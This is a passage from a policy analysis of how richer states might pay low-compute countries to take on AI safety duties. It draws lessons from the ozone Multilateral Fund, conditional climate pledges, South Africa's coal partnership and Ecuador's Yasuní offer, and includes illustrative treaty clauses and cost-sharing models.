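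Finally, the sentence may be a political statement, which developing countries can cite when they ask for money and donors can sign without expecting a court to apply it. The parties often use these clauses this way. *Resource mobilization* (2025), a decision of the Convention on Biological Diversity's governing conference, recalls Article 20 of the convention as the basis for raising funds rather than as an excuse for a country that missed a target.

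The International Court of Justice could have settled the question for the climate convention, but Ahmed complains that it mentioned Article 4.7 only in brackets and never explained how finance affects developing countries' compliance. The omission matters more now that those countries' duties look firmer. In 2016 Wewerinke-Singh and Doebbler saw only weak legal commitments in the Paris Agreement, mainly to report. Rajamani, in *The International Court of Justice on the Mitigation Obligations*, finds that the Court has since strengthened the duties to cut emissions in some respects, including by making them more precise.

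On balance, the wording of Article 4.7 reads more like a prediction than a condition, although the bargain behind it supports treating it as a condition. A drafter who wants either result should state it explicitly.

### What recipients can do if donors do not pay

It was unclear whether the Montreal Protocol legally required donors to contribute to the Multilateral Fund. The United States argued that it did not. Duval disagrees, because Article 10 provides that the Fund "shall be financed by contributions" from developed countries, while contributions from other parties "shall be encouraged", and the contrast would make little sense if both were voluntary. This dispute was the main reason the parties failed in 1992 to adopt a list of examples of non-compliance that included not paying into the Fund.

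Duval finds few ways for developing countries to collect the money, even if it was owed. A developing country could withdraw, but only four years after its obligations began and with a further year's notice. As a non-party, it would then face the Protocol's bans on trade in the controlled chemicals and on imports of products that contain them. India threatened to leave in 1994 over unpaid contributions, but Duval thinks developing countries had too much to lose for such threats to work well.

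General treaty law does not help much either. A country that suffers from a serious breach of a treaty may suspend it, but in Duval's analysis only in its relations with the party at fault. This makes sense for trade concessions, which a country can withdraw from one partner at a time, but little sense for the ozone layer, since releasing CFCs harms every country and not just the donor at fault. A country could also claim that its circumstances had fundamentally changed, but if it withdrew on that ground it would face the same trade bans.

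A formal complaint might have led nowhere, because the committee that examines non-compliance could only make recommendations. Duval concludes that developing countries have "little recourse" beyond exposing donors that don't pay and acting as a bloc. Under the consolidated text in NUS Centre for International Law's *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, the parties can speed up a phase-out by a vote that binds everyone, but only if a majority of the developing countries agree. As a bloc, developing countries can therefore refuse faster cuts until they receive the money for the earlier ones.

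The notification procedure is the best option for recipients that cannot meet a deadline. It lets them stay in the treaty while they report the shortfall to the other parties. It protects recipients but does not make anyone pay.

A low-compute state could leave a non-binding AI declaration immediately and without facing trade bans, though it could lose any other benefits that donors had tied to the declaration. Its threat to leave would be more believable than India's was, but it would influence donors only to the extent that they valued the state's safety measures.

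### What a clause has to settle

Most of the disputes above began with a question the drafters left open. An AI clause would have to address at least five such questions, starting with what counts as support.

Donors can count the same money twice if a treaty's text allows it. *Climate finance* (2025), by the Russian legal research centre ICLRC, warns that differences in accounting make climate finance figures hard to compare and allow old flows to reappear under a new label. Under the Montreal Protocol, a donor can count direct aid to a developing country towards its contribution, up to a limit, only if the aid strictly concerns compliance, adds to existing resources and covers agreed costs. An AI declaration would need a similar test to exclude a cloud subscription that a ministry already had or a training course that a company was going to run anyway.

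Rules on what a fund may finance can also be too narrow. In the 1990s the Global Environment Facility, which channels money under the climate convention, required projects to have global benefits. This made it hard to finance adaptation projects such as sea walls, which have only local benefits. An AI fund with the same rule might pay for incident reports that other countries can use, but not for securing a hospital's computers.

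The amount is hard to settle because the environmental treaties mostly promise to cover a type of cost rather than pay a fixed sum. Donors are to meet the "agreed" incremental costs, meaning the extra costs that a duty causes. Because these costs must be agreed, the fund's negotiators have a say in the figure and a recipient can't set it alone. The ozone negotiators could write in the Protocol's preamble that "the magnitude of funds necessary is predictable". Nobody can yet write that about AI safety, because there is little experience of what a data-centre inspection costs or how many a country will need. A fixed sum would be easier to check, but it might be wrong within a couple of years.

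The text also has to define when support has arrived, and someone has to certify that it has. According to Duval, by October 1994 governments had pledged $393 million to the Multilateral Fund for its first years and paid in $216 million, of which the Fund had disbursed $25 million. A donor could have counted its pledge or its payment as support, while a factory owner waiting for new equipment would have counted neither. If the recipient certifies arrival, it can understate what it received, and if the donors do, they can overstate it. Drafters should also decide what happens if the certifier never reports, since any default will give one side a reason to delay.

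When only part of the support comes, a duty can shrink in proportion, lapse completely or wait. "The extent to which" in Article 4.7 suggests that it shrinks. A regulator can do fewer inspections, but a licensing law is either in force or not. If the whole duty lapses below a fixed amount, a country that is one dollar short owes nothing, which gives its government a strong incentive to claim a shortfall. The Montreal procedure leaves the duty in place and postpones the consequences of not meeting it, so there is no need to calculate a proportion or a threshold.

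Some duties should never depend on support. Under the Montreal Protocol, a developing country may notify the secretariat that it cannot meet its limits on chemicals. It must still report data on production, imports and exports, and stay under the ceiling on consumption per person that applies while its cuts are delayed. Without the data, the other parties could not tell how large the problem was or what the money had achieved. The original Small Quantities Protocol left nuclear inspectors without such data. For AI, the duties to list large data centres each year and to have an official who receives incident reports should be unconditional, because both cost little and donors would need them to judge everything else.

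### Two specimen clauses for an AI declaration

The following clauses are invented illustrations. Return to the imaginary low-compute state to which a group of richer states promised $40 million. The drafters of its joint statement could borrow from the climate convention:

> *Illustration A (vague).* The participants recognise that the extent to which states with little computing capacity carry out these commitments will depend on adequate and timely financial and technical support.

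Or they could try to answer the five questions:

> *Illustration B (precise).*
> 1. The supporting states intend to provide $40 million in money, training and equipment by the end of 2029, in addition to any aid announced before today.
> 2. Each January an auditor chosen by both sides will publish the value of what the recipient has received. If the auditor does not report, a substitute named in the annex will.
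> 3. The recipient intends to bring its licensing rule into force once it has received $10 million, and to carry out three data-centre inspections for each further $1 million.
> 4. The recipient will list its large data centres every year and report serious incidents every quarter, however much support it receives.

Suppose only $20 million arrives. Under Illustration A, the government can say that half the money was not adequate and do nothing. The donors can answer that $20 million was plenty for a country with a dozen data centres, or add an old training programme to their total and claim to have provided $30 million. Nobody is assigned to decide who is right. Even the commitment to report incidents is in doubt, because the condition covers every commitment in the declaration.

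Under Illustration B, the auditor reports $20 million, excluding the old programme. The licensing rule is in force because the first $10 million has arrived, but the recipient owes 30 inspections instead of the 90 due under full funding. Half the money funds only a third of the inspections because the first $10 million goes to setting up the licensing office, which costs about the same however many data centres it inspects. The yearly list and the quarterly reports continue in full. Both sides can see how many inspections were lost because of the missing money, and a donor that pays another $1 million knows it should get three more.

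Illustration B can still fail. A donor that only wanted a rule on paper could stop at $10 million, and the recipient could make its 30 inspections very short. The price of an inspection is also a guess that the parties would need to revise after a year or two. They might not even agree to Illustration B, since a finance ministry that would sign Illustration A without much thought may object to every number in it. One compromise is to put the vague sentence in the declaration that all states sign, and the numbers in a separate schedule for each recipient. The declaration would then have to include the unconditional duties, because otherwise a state that never agreed a schedule would owe nothing.

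## Have exchanges of money for restraint worked in environmental agreements?

The Montreal Protocol ended up with both halves of that compromise. It has one general condition for all developing countries, and individual countries also have their own plans, with limits and a budget. It is the best evidence that governments will accept restraint in return for money. Three later climate exchanges were looser in form and achieved much less. One collapsed after donors had paid less than 1% of the price.

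### The fund that India and China waited for

In 1987 developing countries used small amounts of ozone-depleting chemicals, but nobody expected this to last, because CFCs were cheap, safe to handle and useful to any country starting to make refrigerators. DeSombre (2000), in *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol*, cites an estimate that India and China alone would account for a third of world consumption by 2008. Closing every CFC plant in rich countries might therefore not have been enough to protect the ozone layer.

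The treaty's first inducements were the ten-year grace period and the restriction on trade with non-parties. The restriction gave countries that imported CFCs a good reason to join, but it put little pressure on countries that made their own. India and China could supply themselves and could also have sold CFCs to other countries that stayed out. By the time of the London negotiations, Mexico, Nigeria and Venezuela were the only major CFC-using developing countries in the treaty.

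India and China could therefore wait for something better than the original text's vague recognition of their needs. After the parties agreed in London to create the Multilateral Fund, China joined the treaty almost immediately and India followed in 1992. The trade restriction had been in the treaty since 1987 and neither country had joined, so the Fund is the likelier cause. The restriction probably helped, because every new member shrank the market outside the treaty and made staying out more expensive.

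The United States at first opposed a fund, fearing that developing countries would demand the same in every later environmental negotiation. The parties tried to reassure it with a sentence saying that the Fund set no precedent for arrangements on other issues. But DeSombre notes that every major global environmental agreement negotiated since has offered developing countries aid for their extra costs.

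### Paying the extra cost

The treaty's *Article 10*, published by the Ozone Secretariat, requires the Fund to meet "all agreed incremental costs" of complying with the Protocol. The parties decide which categories of cost qualify, and the Fund does not pay for anything another fund has already covered.

The size of a grant depends heavily on which incremental costs are "agreed". Suppose a refrigerator factory needs $900,000 of new equipment for a CFC-free production line, but the owner would have spent $200,000 of that anyway to replace a worn-out machine. The incremental capital cost is $700,000. The new chemicals also add $150,000 a year to the factory's running costs. The grant is $850,000 if the Fund covers one year of these added costs and $1.3 million if it covers four, for the same reduction in CFCs.

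Governments argued over this choice. In a declaration reproduced in the Ozone Secretariat's *Annex V*, ten developing countries, including China, India, Brazil and Malaysia, asked the Fund to consider up to four years of operating costs. They also wanted full support for companies that exported their products, and warned that restricting access to the Fund could weaken developing countries' commitment to the phase-out. The signatories seem to have been ready to make their phase-out conditional on access to the Fund.

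A committee of fourteen governments, seven from each side, approves the spending. The committee was stricter than the agencies running the projects had expected. At its third meeting it rejected all of their work programmes as confusing and overlapping, and it later let the Fund's staff return weak proposals without first showing them to the committee.

The committee needed to be strict because a country that is paid to stop doing something can gain by doing more of it first. Developing countries could legally increase their consumption during the grace period, and higher consumption in the late 1990s raised the level at which the treaty would later freeze it. DeSombre reports that in 1996 China applied for money to convert one plant making halons (ozone-depleting chemicals used in fire extinguishers) while it was building others. The committee disallowed this kind of funding, refused to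 pay for closing or converting any plant built after August 1995, and required a country to show that its total consumption of a chemical was falling before it received money for a production plant.

An AI fund would need a similar cut-off date. Otherwise, a government could announce a large data centre with no customer checks and then ask donors to pay it to change the plan.

Much of the Fund's later support goes to national phase-out plans rather than single factories. Each country accepts a schedule of limits for a whole sector or chemical, and the Fund pays in instalments, with an independent check for each one.

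### How much arrived

Developed countries had contributed more than $847 million to the Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund by early 1999. Dreyfus, Wei and colleagues put the total at $4.4 billion by May 2023, of which the Fund had disbursed $3.6 billion in 144 countries (*Ambitious Replenishment of the Multilateral Fund for Implementation of the Montreal Protocol*, 2023). The United States was the largest contributor in the 1990s, providing about a quarter of the money, according to *International Environment* (1997), testimony by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress.

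Governments refill the Fund every three years. The totals can mislead, because they include money left over from earlier periods.

| Period | Budget | New contributions | Carried over, with interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021–2023 | $540 million | $475 million | $65 million |
| 2024–2026 | $965 million | $526 million | $439 million |
| 2027–2029 | $695 million | $360 million | $335 million |

The record budget for 2024–2026, adopted in the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXV/1*, was therefore only a modest increase in new money. In November 2026 the parties cut new contributions by almost a third. According to allAfrica's *Rwanda*, the treaty's expert panel had estimated that developing countries would need between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion for 2027–2029. The parties approved $695 million, less than 60% of the lower figure. EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones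 de dólares* (2026) reports that many delegates said the sum did not reflect real needs.

The size of the budget has drawn complaints before. In *Montreal Protocol Birthday Talks End on Upbeat Note*, NRDC, an American environmental group, welcomed an earlier $540 million package but noted that it was too small to pay for cuts well ahead of schedule. The latest gap is larger and concerns the cost of basic compliance. The next few years will show how well developing countries keep to their limits when the Fund can pay for only part of the work.

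### What the ozone money bought

In 2000 DeSombre was still unsure whether the large developing countries would stop using the chemicals at all. By then China made 90% of the world's halons, and Malaysia had said it would delay its CFC phase-out until more funding was available. She feared that growing production would let such countries demand ever higher payments.

Developing countries mostly complied. MOPAN's *Multilateral Fund for the Implementation of the Montreal Protocol* (2020) found that the Fund had met or was on track to meet the vast majority of the treaty's targets for developing countries. MOPAN is a network of 19 mostly donor governments that assesses the organisations they pay for, so it has some interest in reporting success, but it also found the Fund's own evaluations too uncritical and wanted more attention to whether results last. Countries worldwide have phased out 99.5%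 of ozone-depleting substances, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026).

MOPAN's worry about lasting results came from an actual case. Scientists measuring the atmosphere had found large emissions of CFC-11, a chemical that every country was supposed to have stopped making, and traced much of the CFC-11 to eastern China. The Fund's committee responded by cutting $252.7 million from funding it had already agreed to, Dreyfus and colleagues report. The measurements had revealed a failure of paid restraint that no one had noticed in the official reports. KT Press describes a similar gap today between countries' reported emissions of HFC-23, an industrial by-product, and the emissions scientists measure.

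The Fund also used money to encourage countries to accept new limits on hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) under the Kigali Amendment of 2016. HFCs replaced CFCs in many products and do not harm the ozone layer, but they warm the climate. Seventeen donors offered about $27 million on top of their regular contributions. NDC Partnership's *Multilateral Fund for the Implementation of the Montreal Protocol* explains that a developing country could receive a share if it was on the earlier of two schedules for cutting HFCs and had either ratified the amendment or formally stated that it intended to. The money paid for preparations such as licensing systems, reporting and training.

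A country could meet this provider-side condition with a letter. Donors risked little because the sums were small and the preparations were useful anyway, and governments could start without first winning a vote in parliament. A non-binding AI exchange could begin in the same way. By February 2020, 93 parties had ratified the Kigali Amendment, and allAfrica reports that the number has since reached 176 of 198. But $27 million is too little to explain much of that, and countries had another reason to ratify, since the amendment will restrict trade in HFCs with those that stay outside it.

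### What else pushed in the same direction

Dreyfus and colleagues, who argue for a larger budget, calculate that the Fund prevented greenhouse gas emissions at a cost of seven cents a tonne. They divide the $3.6 billion by 51 billion tonnes of avoided emissions, which credits the Fund with every tonne. Some of those cuts would have happened without the Fund, because the chemical industry had already changed by the time developing countries had to act.

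DeSombre shows that most substitutes for CFCs weren't available when governments signed the Protocol, though people often assume they were. DuPont, the largest American producer, had stopped looking for substitutes at the start of the 1980s and began again only in 1986, when regulation looked likely. Many substitutes cost five to ten times as much as the chemicals they replaced. Companies invested in them because they expected the treaty to create a large market of customers with no other choice.

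Taxes then narrowed the price difference. The United States began taxing CFCs in 1990 at $1.37 a pound and had raised the rate to $5.35 by 1995. The tax roughly tripled the price of many ozone-depleting chemicals, and some analysts credit it more than the treaty's limits for the phase-out in rich countries. Developing countries did not have to freeze their CFC consumption until July 1999, three years after rich countries were due to stop, so they could buy equipment that others had already paid to develop.

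Companies in donor countries also gained. Much of the Fund's money bought their equipment, chemicals and expertise, which gave them a reason to support the next contribution. Recent projects suggest that market forces now drive some conversions. *United Nations Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO) secures funding for 43 projects*, a UNIDO press release carried by Zawya, reports that Brazilian companies are converting more product lines than the Fund is paying for. UNIDO presents this as a success, but it could also mean that some of the companies would have converted without a grant.

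The money probably mattered most for bringing India and China into the Montreal Protocol and for how fast developing countries acted afterwards. It is much harder to argue that the same money could have bought the same restraint without a substitute for CFCs.

### Climate pledges with a condition attached

Under the Paris Agreement, many developing countries have pledged a modest emissions cut that they will make alone and a deeper one that they will make if they receive finance and technology. Pauw, Castro and colleagues (2020), in *Conditional nationally determined contributions in the Paris Agreement*, examined 168 first-round pledges and found that 136 depended at least partly on outside support. Few stated the cost of the conditional part clearly enough for a donor to act on it.

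The United Nations Environment Programme estimated in 2025 that the world would warm by about 2.3°C this century if countries carried out their pledges in full, including the conditional parts, and by about 2.5°C if they carried out only the unconditional parts.

Nobody can say how much of the difference donors have paid for, or which cuts they funded. Rich countries promised in 2009 to mobilise $100 billion a year by 2020, and by the OECD's count they first did so in 2022. But they report this money by country and project, and don't match it to the conditions in the pledges. A loan for a wind farm in Kenya counts towards the total whether or not Kenya had made the wind farm conditional on a loan. A government that received half of what it wanted therefore can't show that donors left its condition unmet.

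Governments have still kept writing pledges. UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), a draft from the November climate conference in Turkey, counts 167 parties that had submitted new ones. The donors' side of the exchange is just as vague. Ajay Mathur, who led India's negotiators in Paris, said a text at the same conference had a roadmap for finance to help countries adapt to climate change but no number. He added that the baseline for tripling this finance would remain undecided until November 2027, according to Business Standard's *EU, Russia and Arab states derail COP31 talks*.

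These pledges are weak evidence against conditional commitments in general, because no donor agreed to any of the conditions. They are closer to unilateral offers, most of which do not state a price. An AI declaration that invited each low-compute state to name its own conditions would probably produce similar pledges.

### South Africa's coal

South Africa's Just Energy Transition Partnership is the closest precedent in form, because it is a non-binding exchange between named governments for a stated sum. Britain, France, Germany, the United States and the European Union promised in a political declaration in November 2021 to mobilise an initial $8.5 billion over three to five years. South Africa, which gets most of its electricity from coal, promised to move away from coal faster and to aim for the more ambitious end of its climate pledge. The declaration did not tie any payment to closing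 a particular power station.

The $8.5 billion offer was less generous than it looked, because South Africa would have to repay nearly all of it. When the country published its investment plan a year later, grants made up only about 4% of the money. About 63% was concessional loans, which charge less than the market rate, and the rest was commercial loans and guarantees. The plan put South Africa's total need at about $98 billion over five years.

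Some of the money came quickly, with France and Germany each lending €300 million in late 2022. The old Komati coal station closed at about the same time, but the state electricity company had long planned to retire it, so the partnership deserves little of the credit. Then power cuts became so severe that the government and the company postponed the closure of three other coal stations until 2030. A loan could make closing a station cheaper, but a government whose voters faced power cuts still had good reason to keep it open.

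The United States withdrew from the partnership with South Africa in early 2025, after a change of president. South Africa's government said that this cancelled $56 million in grants and about $1 billion in possible commercial investment. Because other donors had joined since 2021, the total on offer fell only from $13.8 billion to $12.8 billion. The United States also left similar partnerships with Indonesia and Vietnam.

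South Africa had no legal claim to the missing money, but it had other donors. If the United States had been the only donor, the partnership would have ended. For AI, the protection of having several donors may be hard to get, because one country supplies so much of the technology that recipients would want.

### Ecuador's oil

In 2007 Ecuador's president, Rafael Correa, offered to leave about 850 million barrels of oil under Yasuní, a national park in the Amazon rainforest. This was roughly a fifth of the country's reserves. In return he asked the rest of the world for $3.6 billion over thirteen years, about half of what Ecuador expected to earn from the oil. The United Nations Development Programme agreed in 2010 to run a trust fund for the payments.

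Correa ended the offer in August 2013. He said the fund had received only about $13 million, or 0.37% of the target. Ecuador began pumping the oil in 2016.

Donors had several reasons to hesitate. They would have been paying Ecuador never to drill, and future presidents would have had to keep that promise. Ecuador offered certificates that promised a refund if it drilled, but it had defaulted on some of its foreign bonds as recently as 2008. Correa's government also kept a drilling plan ready, which made the offer look like a threat. Germany showed early interest but declined to pay into the fund, and its development minister worried that other oil producers would ask for similar payments.

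Correa relied on voluntary contributions, and Ecuador had no way to make any single donor much worse off for refusing. If Germany paid, every other country would enjoy the same climate benefit, and if it didn't, it would bear only a tiny share of the loss. The ozone negotiators dealt with this problem by assigning each rich country a share of the bill according to the scale that the United Nations uses for its own budget.

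In an August 2023 referendum, 59% of Ecuadorian voters chose to stop oil drilling in part of Yasuní National Park, although no one was offering payment. The government has been slow to close the wells, but the vote suggests that domestic opinion can sometimes lead a country to limit drilling when foreign money has not.

### How much of this carries over to AI

Only the ozone exchange clearly succeeded, so any explanation of why it worked is partly guesswork. Five of its features stand out because each was missing from at least one of the climate cases. AI already has one of them, has another three for some safety duties but not for others, and lacks the fifth entirely.

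AI commitments share one feature with the ozone agreement, which is that countries can lose by staying out. India and China could make their own CFCs, but very few countries can make advanced AI chips, and the United States already considers a country's export controls when it decides on licences. This may be more leverage than the ozone negotiators had. But this leverage belongs to one government, which can use it for purposes unrelated to safety.

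The ozone exchange also covered conduct that outsiders could measure. Ozone-depleting chemicals come from a limited number of factories, leave customs records and eventually reach the air, where scientists can detect them even if every official report is false. Chip shipments leave customs records too, but nothing comparable would reveal an unreported training run inside a data centre, so a fund meant to reward honest reports about such runs could pay for false ones for years.

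An AI fund could estimate an inspector's salary or the cost of a course for customs officers, just as it was possible to estimate the extra cost of converting a factory. The investment a country loses by turning away a data centre is much harder to estimate. Like the value of Ecuador's oil, it depends on a future market, and the government asking for compensation has an incentive to overestimate it.

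Recipients of ozone money also kept what they cared about, since a converted factory still made refrigerators. But South Africa had to give up electricity during a shortage, and Ecuador had to give up the Yasuní oil altogether. Incident reports, controls on re-exported chips and tests in local languages resemble the factory conversion because they all leave a country free to use AI. Refusing projects that other states have banned is closer to giving up the Yasuní oil, and donors should expect it to be the most expensive duty to buy and the easiest for a later government to abandon.

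AI has no standing fund with joint control and a regular budget. Governments could create one, although the countries that set up the ozone fund did so under a binding treaty.

Even a well-run fund might find AI duties harder to manage than ozone ones, because it would mostly pay for people. The Multilateral Fund supports an ozone office in every developing country in the treaty and, by Dreyfus and colleagues' count, has helped train more than 64,000 customs officials. But MOPAN found that the Fund monitors such work less well than investment projects. Inspectors can see that a factory has replaced its machines, but they can't tell from a list of trained officials how many smuggled shipments those officials stopped.

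## Who should pay for AI safety duties, and how much?

A fund that mostly pays salaries needs money every year, so its donors would have to agree on how to divide the cost. The ozone negotiators used the UN's budget scale, but climate negotiators never agreed on a rule. Mittiga (2019) explains in *Allocating the Burdens of Climate Action* that the climate convention asks states to act fairly without defining fairness. Governments have since appealed to fairness whenever a target looked too strict for themselves or too lenient for someone else, and AI negotiators should expect the same.

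### Dividing the bill

According to Mittiga, climate ethicists have largely converged on three principles for deciding who should pay. Under the polluter-pays principle, those who caused the problem pay in proportion to their contribution. Under the ability-to-pay principle, the wealthy pay in proportion to their wealth, and under the beneficiary-pays principle, those who gained from the harmful activity pay. For AI, the "polluters" would be those who create the risk, mainly the developers of the most capable models and the states that host them.

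The table applies these principles to an imaginary fund that needs $100 million a year. The risk column uses Epoch AI's estimates of the AI compute supplied since 2022. The ability column uses UN regular budget shares for 2025–2027, as reported by The Japan Times (2024). Nobody has measured the benefits in a comparable way, so the last column is only a judgement.

| Payer | Those who create the risk pay | Those able to pay do | Those who benefit pay |
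|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $72 million | $22 million | A large share, as home to most leading developers |
| China | $10 million | $20 million | A substantial share |
| Japan, a rich state without a frontier developer | Part of the $18 million left for all other countries | $6.9 million | A moderate share, as a user of AI |
| AI companies | Most of the American and Chinese shares, if their governments pass on the bill | Could afford the whole sum | The largest share |

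The United States would pay more than three times as much under the risk principle as under the ability principle, while China would pay half as much. The choice of measure also matters. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips but only 10% of the computing performance, because its chips are weaker, according to a Taiwanese news report on Epoch AI's figures (何, 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*). American developers produced 50 notable models in 2025 and Chinese developers 30, according to La Nación's *Estados Unidos concentra la mayor cantidad de centros de datos*. If donors counted models instead of computing performance, the United States would owe less than twice as much as China, rather than seven times as much.

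None of these measures comes close to measuring danger. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it, but a chip can be used to train a dangerous model, test a model for dangers or recommend videos. Under a charge on compute, careful and careless developers would pay the same for the same amount of computing.

In other ways, the polluter-pays principle suits AI better than climate. Mittiga discusses two common objections to charging states for past emissions, that many polluters are dead and that for a long time polluters could not have known about the harm. The companies behind today's frontier models still exist, and several have publicly warned about the dangers of their own products, so they could hardly claim not to have known.

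Governments could charge AI developers for safety duties. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which draws on the views of 272 experts, concludes that primary responsibility should stay with developers and those who govern them. Large companies can afford to pay. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle raised $194 billion from bonds in the first half of 2026 alone, according to The Business Times' *The perverse effects of the AI investment boom* (2026). But a country that charged only its own developers would put them at a disadvantage to foreign rivals, so at least the United States and China would probably have to agree on a levy.

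The beneficiary-pays principle would, awkwardly, charge poor states too if they gain from AI. The World Bank estimates that AI could make 16.2% of jobs in developing economies meaningfully more productive, compared with 18.7% in rich ones, according to Cameroon Concord News' *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth*. These gains are still mostly a forecast. International Monetary Fund head Kristalina Georgieva said in October 2026 that the AI boom "largely bypasses" most economies outside the leading group, as The Standard's *AI 'widening economic inequality', IMF boss warns* (2026) reports.

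As a compromise, an AI fund could share costs the way UN peacekeeping does. United Nations figures show that the five permanent members of the Security Council pay about a fifth more towards peacekeeping than towards the regular budget, because of their special responsibility for peace. An AI fund could start from the UN's regular budget scale and add a surcharge for states that host frontier developers. Donors would still argue about the size of the surcharge, but they would not have to agree on how to measure risk.

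### The case against paying

A government that protects its hospitals from AI-assisted attacks primarily benefits its own patients, so the case for foreigners paying is not obvious. The chance to buy chips may also be enough to persuade some governments to take on safety duties. Malaysia, for example, has good reason to check its data centres' customers if the United States will otherwise refuse chip export licences. Donors who funded such checks would be paying for something the state was going to do anyway.

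Donors may also have less to offer than they think. Dennis and colleagues warn that benefit sharing may be redundant if market forces spread AI quickly, and point out that people in most countries can already use the main chatbots. A government will not license data centres in return for a service its citizens already have. A donor could also endanger safety by paying for incident-reporting offices in a hundred countries while leaving its own developers unsupervised. Blomquist and colleagues insist that broad cooperation must not reduce the accountability of the leading developers and states.

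These objections are strong when a duty mainly protects the state performing it, but weak when it mainly protects others. Stricter controls on re-exported chips would reduce Malaysia's trade, and much of the benefit would go to other countries. Market access also gives suppliers little influence over a state that cannot afford advanced chips. Such a state might still be asked to test models in its languages, which would help developers fix faults that affect users everywhere.

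Some people would want richer states to pay even for duties that protect the recipient. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Climate Justice* describes the view that climate burdens should not be separated from the wider distribution of wealth, because climate change affects the same basic interests as poverty. By the same reasoning, a poor state still needs help with hospital security even though its own patients benefit. Someone who considers AI safety in isolation would be more likely to expect the state to pay for that security itself.

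### The smallest payment a state would accept

Whatever fairness requires, a government will refuse an exchange that leaves it worse off. Let *T* be the value of the transfer it receives, *b* the safety benefit it gets from performing the duty, *c* the cost of the duty, and *U* its outside option, meaning what it can obtain if it refuses. It should accept if

T + b − c ≥ U

The smallest transfer the state will accept is therefore U + c − b. Suppose a duty costs the state $10 million (c) and brings it a safety benefit worth $3 million (b), and the state has no other offer (U = 0). The donors must then pay at least $7 million, which is less than the full cost because the state also benefits from the duty.

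Suppose a rival supplier now offers this state computing time worth 5, with no duties attached. If the state can take only one offer, it gets 5 by refusing the safety exchange, so the donors must pay at least 5 + 10 − 3 = 12. If it can take both, it gets the rival's 5 either way and the minimum stays at 7. Donors that demand exclusivity, for example by banning the rival's equipment, therefore raise the minimum they must pay by 5. They might have good security reasons for the ban, but they should count the extra 5 as part of the cost.

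By the same formula, a state sometimes needs less cash or none. If an incident-reporting office costs 1 and brings the state a benefit of 3, the state gains 2 without any transfer. If accepting a duty gives a state access to chips that it values at 8, that access is a transfer larger than the required 7, so no cash is needed. Suppliers can also lower *U* with a threat. A state that expects to lose 4 by refusing would accept a transfer of 3, though it may resent the arrangement and leave as soon as the threat weakens.

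The formula gives only the minimum payment the recipient would accept. An exchange happens only if the donors also value the duty at more than they pay for it, and then pay.

### Why donors pay too little

Suppose four donors each gain 4 from the duty, which costs them 7 in total. Their combined gain is 16, so the exchange is worth making. If they split the cost equally, each pays 1.75 and has a net gain of 2.25.

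But a donor that drops out still gets the full benefit of 4. The other three would pay about 2.33 each and still gain, so they would probably carry on without it. If another donor left, the remaining two would pay 3.50 each and be only 0.50 ahead. Neither would leave, because the last donor would not pay 7 for a benefit of 4 and the duty would lapse. At most two of the four therefore end up paying, and each donor hopes to not be one of them. Possibly nobody pays, since no donor would want to start alone.

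Economists have found the same pattern in models of environmental agreements. Carraro and Siniscalco (1993), in *Strategies for the international protection of the environment*, show that stable coalitions exist but tend to include only a fraction of the negotiating countries. Members can expand the coalition, even to every country, by using part of their gains to pay others to join. But this requires some form of commitment, since a country that helped pay for the expansion may then be tempted to leave and enjoy the results for free.

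Barrett (1999), in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, objects that economists who assume countries can commit not to withdraw from a treaty have assumed away the problem of enforcement. No outside authority can force a state to keep to a treaty, so its members must enforce it themselves with credible threats. He argues that payments alone have almost no effect on how much cooperation countries can sustain under such self-enforcing agreements. In his account, the Montreal Protocol's payments mainly replaced the problem of getting rich countries to cut their own emissions with the problem of getting them to pay for cuts in poor countries.

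The ozone fund may have brought in India and China, but somebody had to keep the donors paying. Barrett attributes much of the participation to the treaty's trade restrictions, and thinks the payments helped make those restrictions fair to countries with little interest in the ozone layer. An AI agreement could similarly combine payments with control over chips. But chip controls would be a poor way to discipline donors, because the United States would be both the main supplier and one of the largest donors.

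The four donors could try to solve their problem by declaring that all their pledges lapse unless everyone pays, so that any donor that dropped out would lose the whole benefit. Barrett's point about renegotiation explains why this threat is weak. If one donor left, the other three would still gain from a new agreement without it, and that donor knows this. Barrett also finds that cooperation is often hardest to sustain when its gains are largest, because deterring free-riders then takes penalties too severe to be credible. That is a reason to begin with cheap duties that many states can support.

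Even binding contributions can go unpaid. The United States paid nothing towards the UN regular budget in 2025, and its unpaid contributions reached nearly $2.2 billion, according to the Better World Campaign, an American group that supports the UN. If the United States had also paid nothing to an AI fund that relied on the UN scale, the fund would have lost more than a fifth of its income that year. A voluntary fund would have even less of a claim on its donors. That would be a problem for the "voluntary financing options" in the UN Secretary-General's report on paying for AI capacity-building, which the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance for the* (2025) cites, and for the proposed Global Fund for AI.

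### Why recipients ask for too much

Donors cannot see *b*, *c* or *U* directly, and the recipient gains by misstating all of them. If the true cost of the duty is 10 and the government claims 14, the apparent minimum rises from 7 to 11. The government can get the same result by claiming that the duty brings it no safety benefit, or by exaggerating a rival's offer.

Donors that suspect states of overstating their costs may offer every state 7. They would then overpay a state that would have accepted 2, and lose an honest one that needed 12. Published pay scales would help donors check salary claims, since they can compare an inspector's pay with what the same government pays its bank supervisors, but would not help them check claims about lost investment.

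Some governments will overstate the cost of their safety duties by mistake. Grigorian (2026), in *Developing Countries Can't Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race*, observes that governments often measure the full budgetary cost of their AI industrial policies poorly. A ministry that has never run an AI inspectorate has even less information on which to base an estimate. Donors could fund one year at an estimated price and use the actual accounts to set the next payment.

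### What the duties might cost

Most poor states have no AI regulator whose budget could serve as a model, and rich countries' institutes do more than a small state would need. Canada's 2024 budget set aside 50 million Canadian dollars over five years for an AI safety institute, or about US$7 million a year, which gives a rough upper estimate of a small state's costs.

The estimates below start with staff costs, and all of their inputs are illustrative. They assume that each employee costs $60,000 a year, including office space and travel, or $180,000 if the government has to compete with technology companies for staff. Other costs, such as databases, outside linguists and access to models, add $0.2 million to $0.7 million per office.

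| Office | Staff | Yearly cost with ordinary pay | Yearly cost with competitive pay |
|---|---|---|---|
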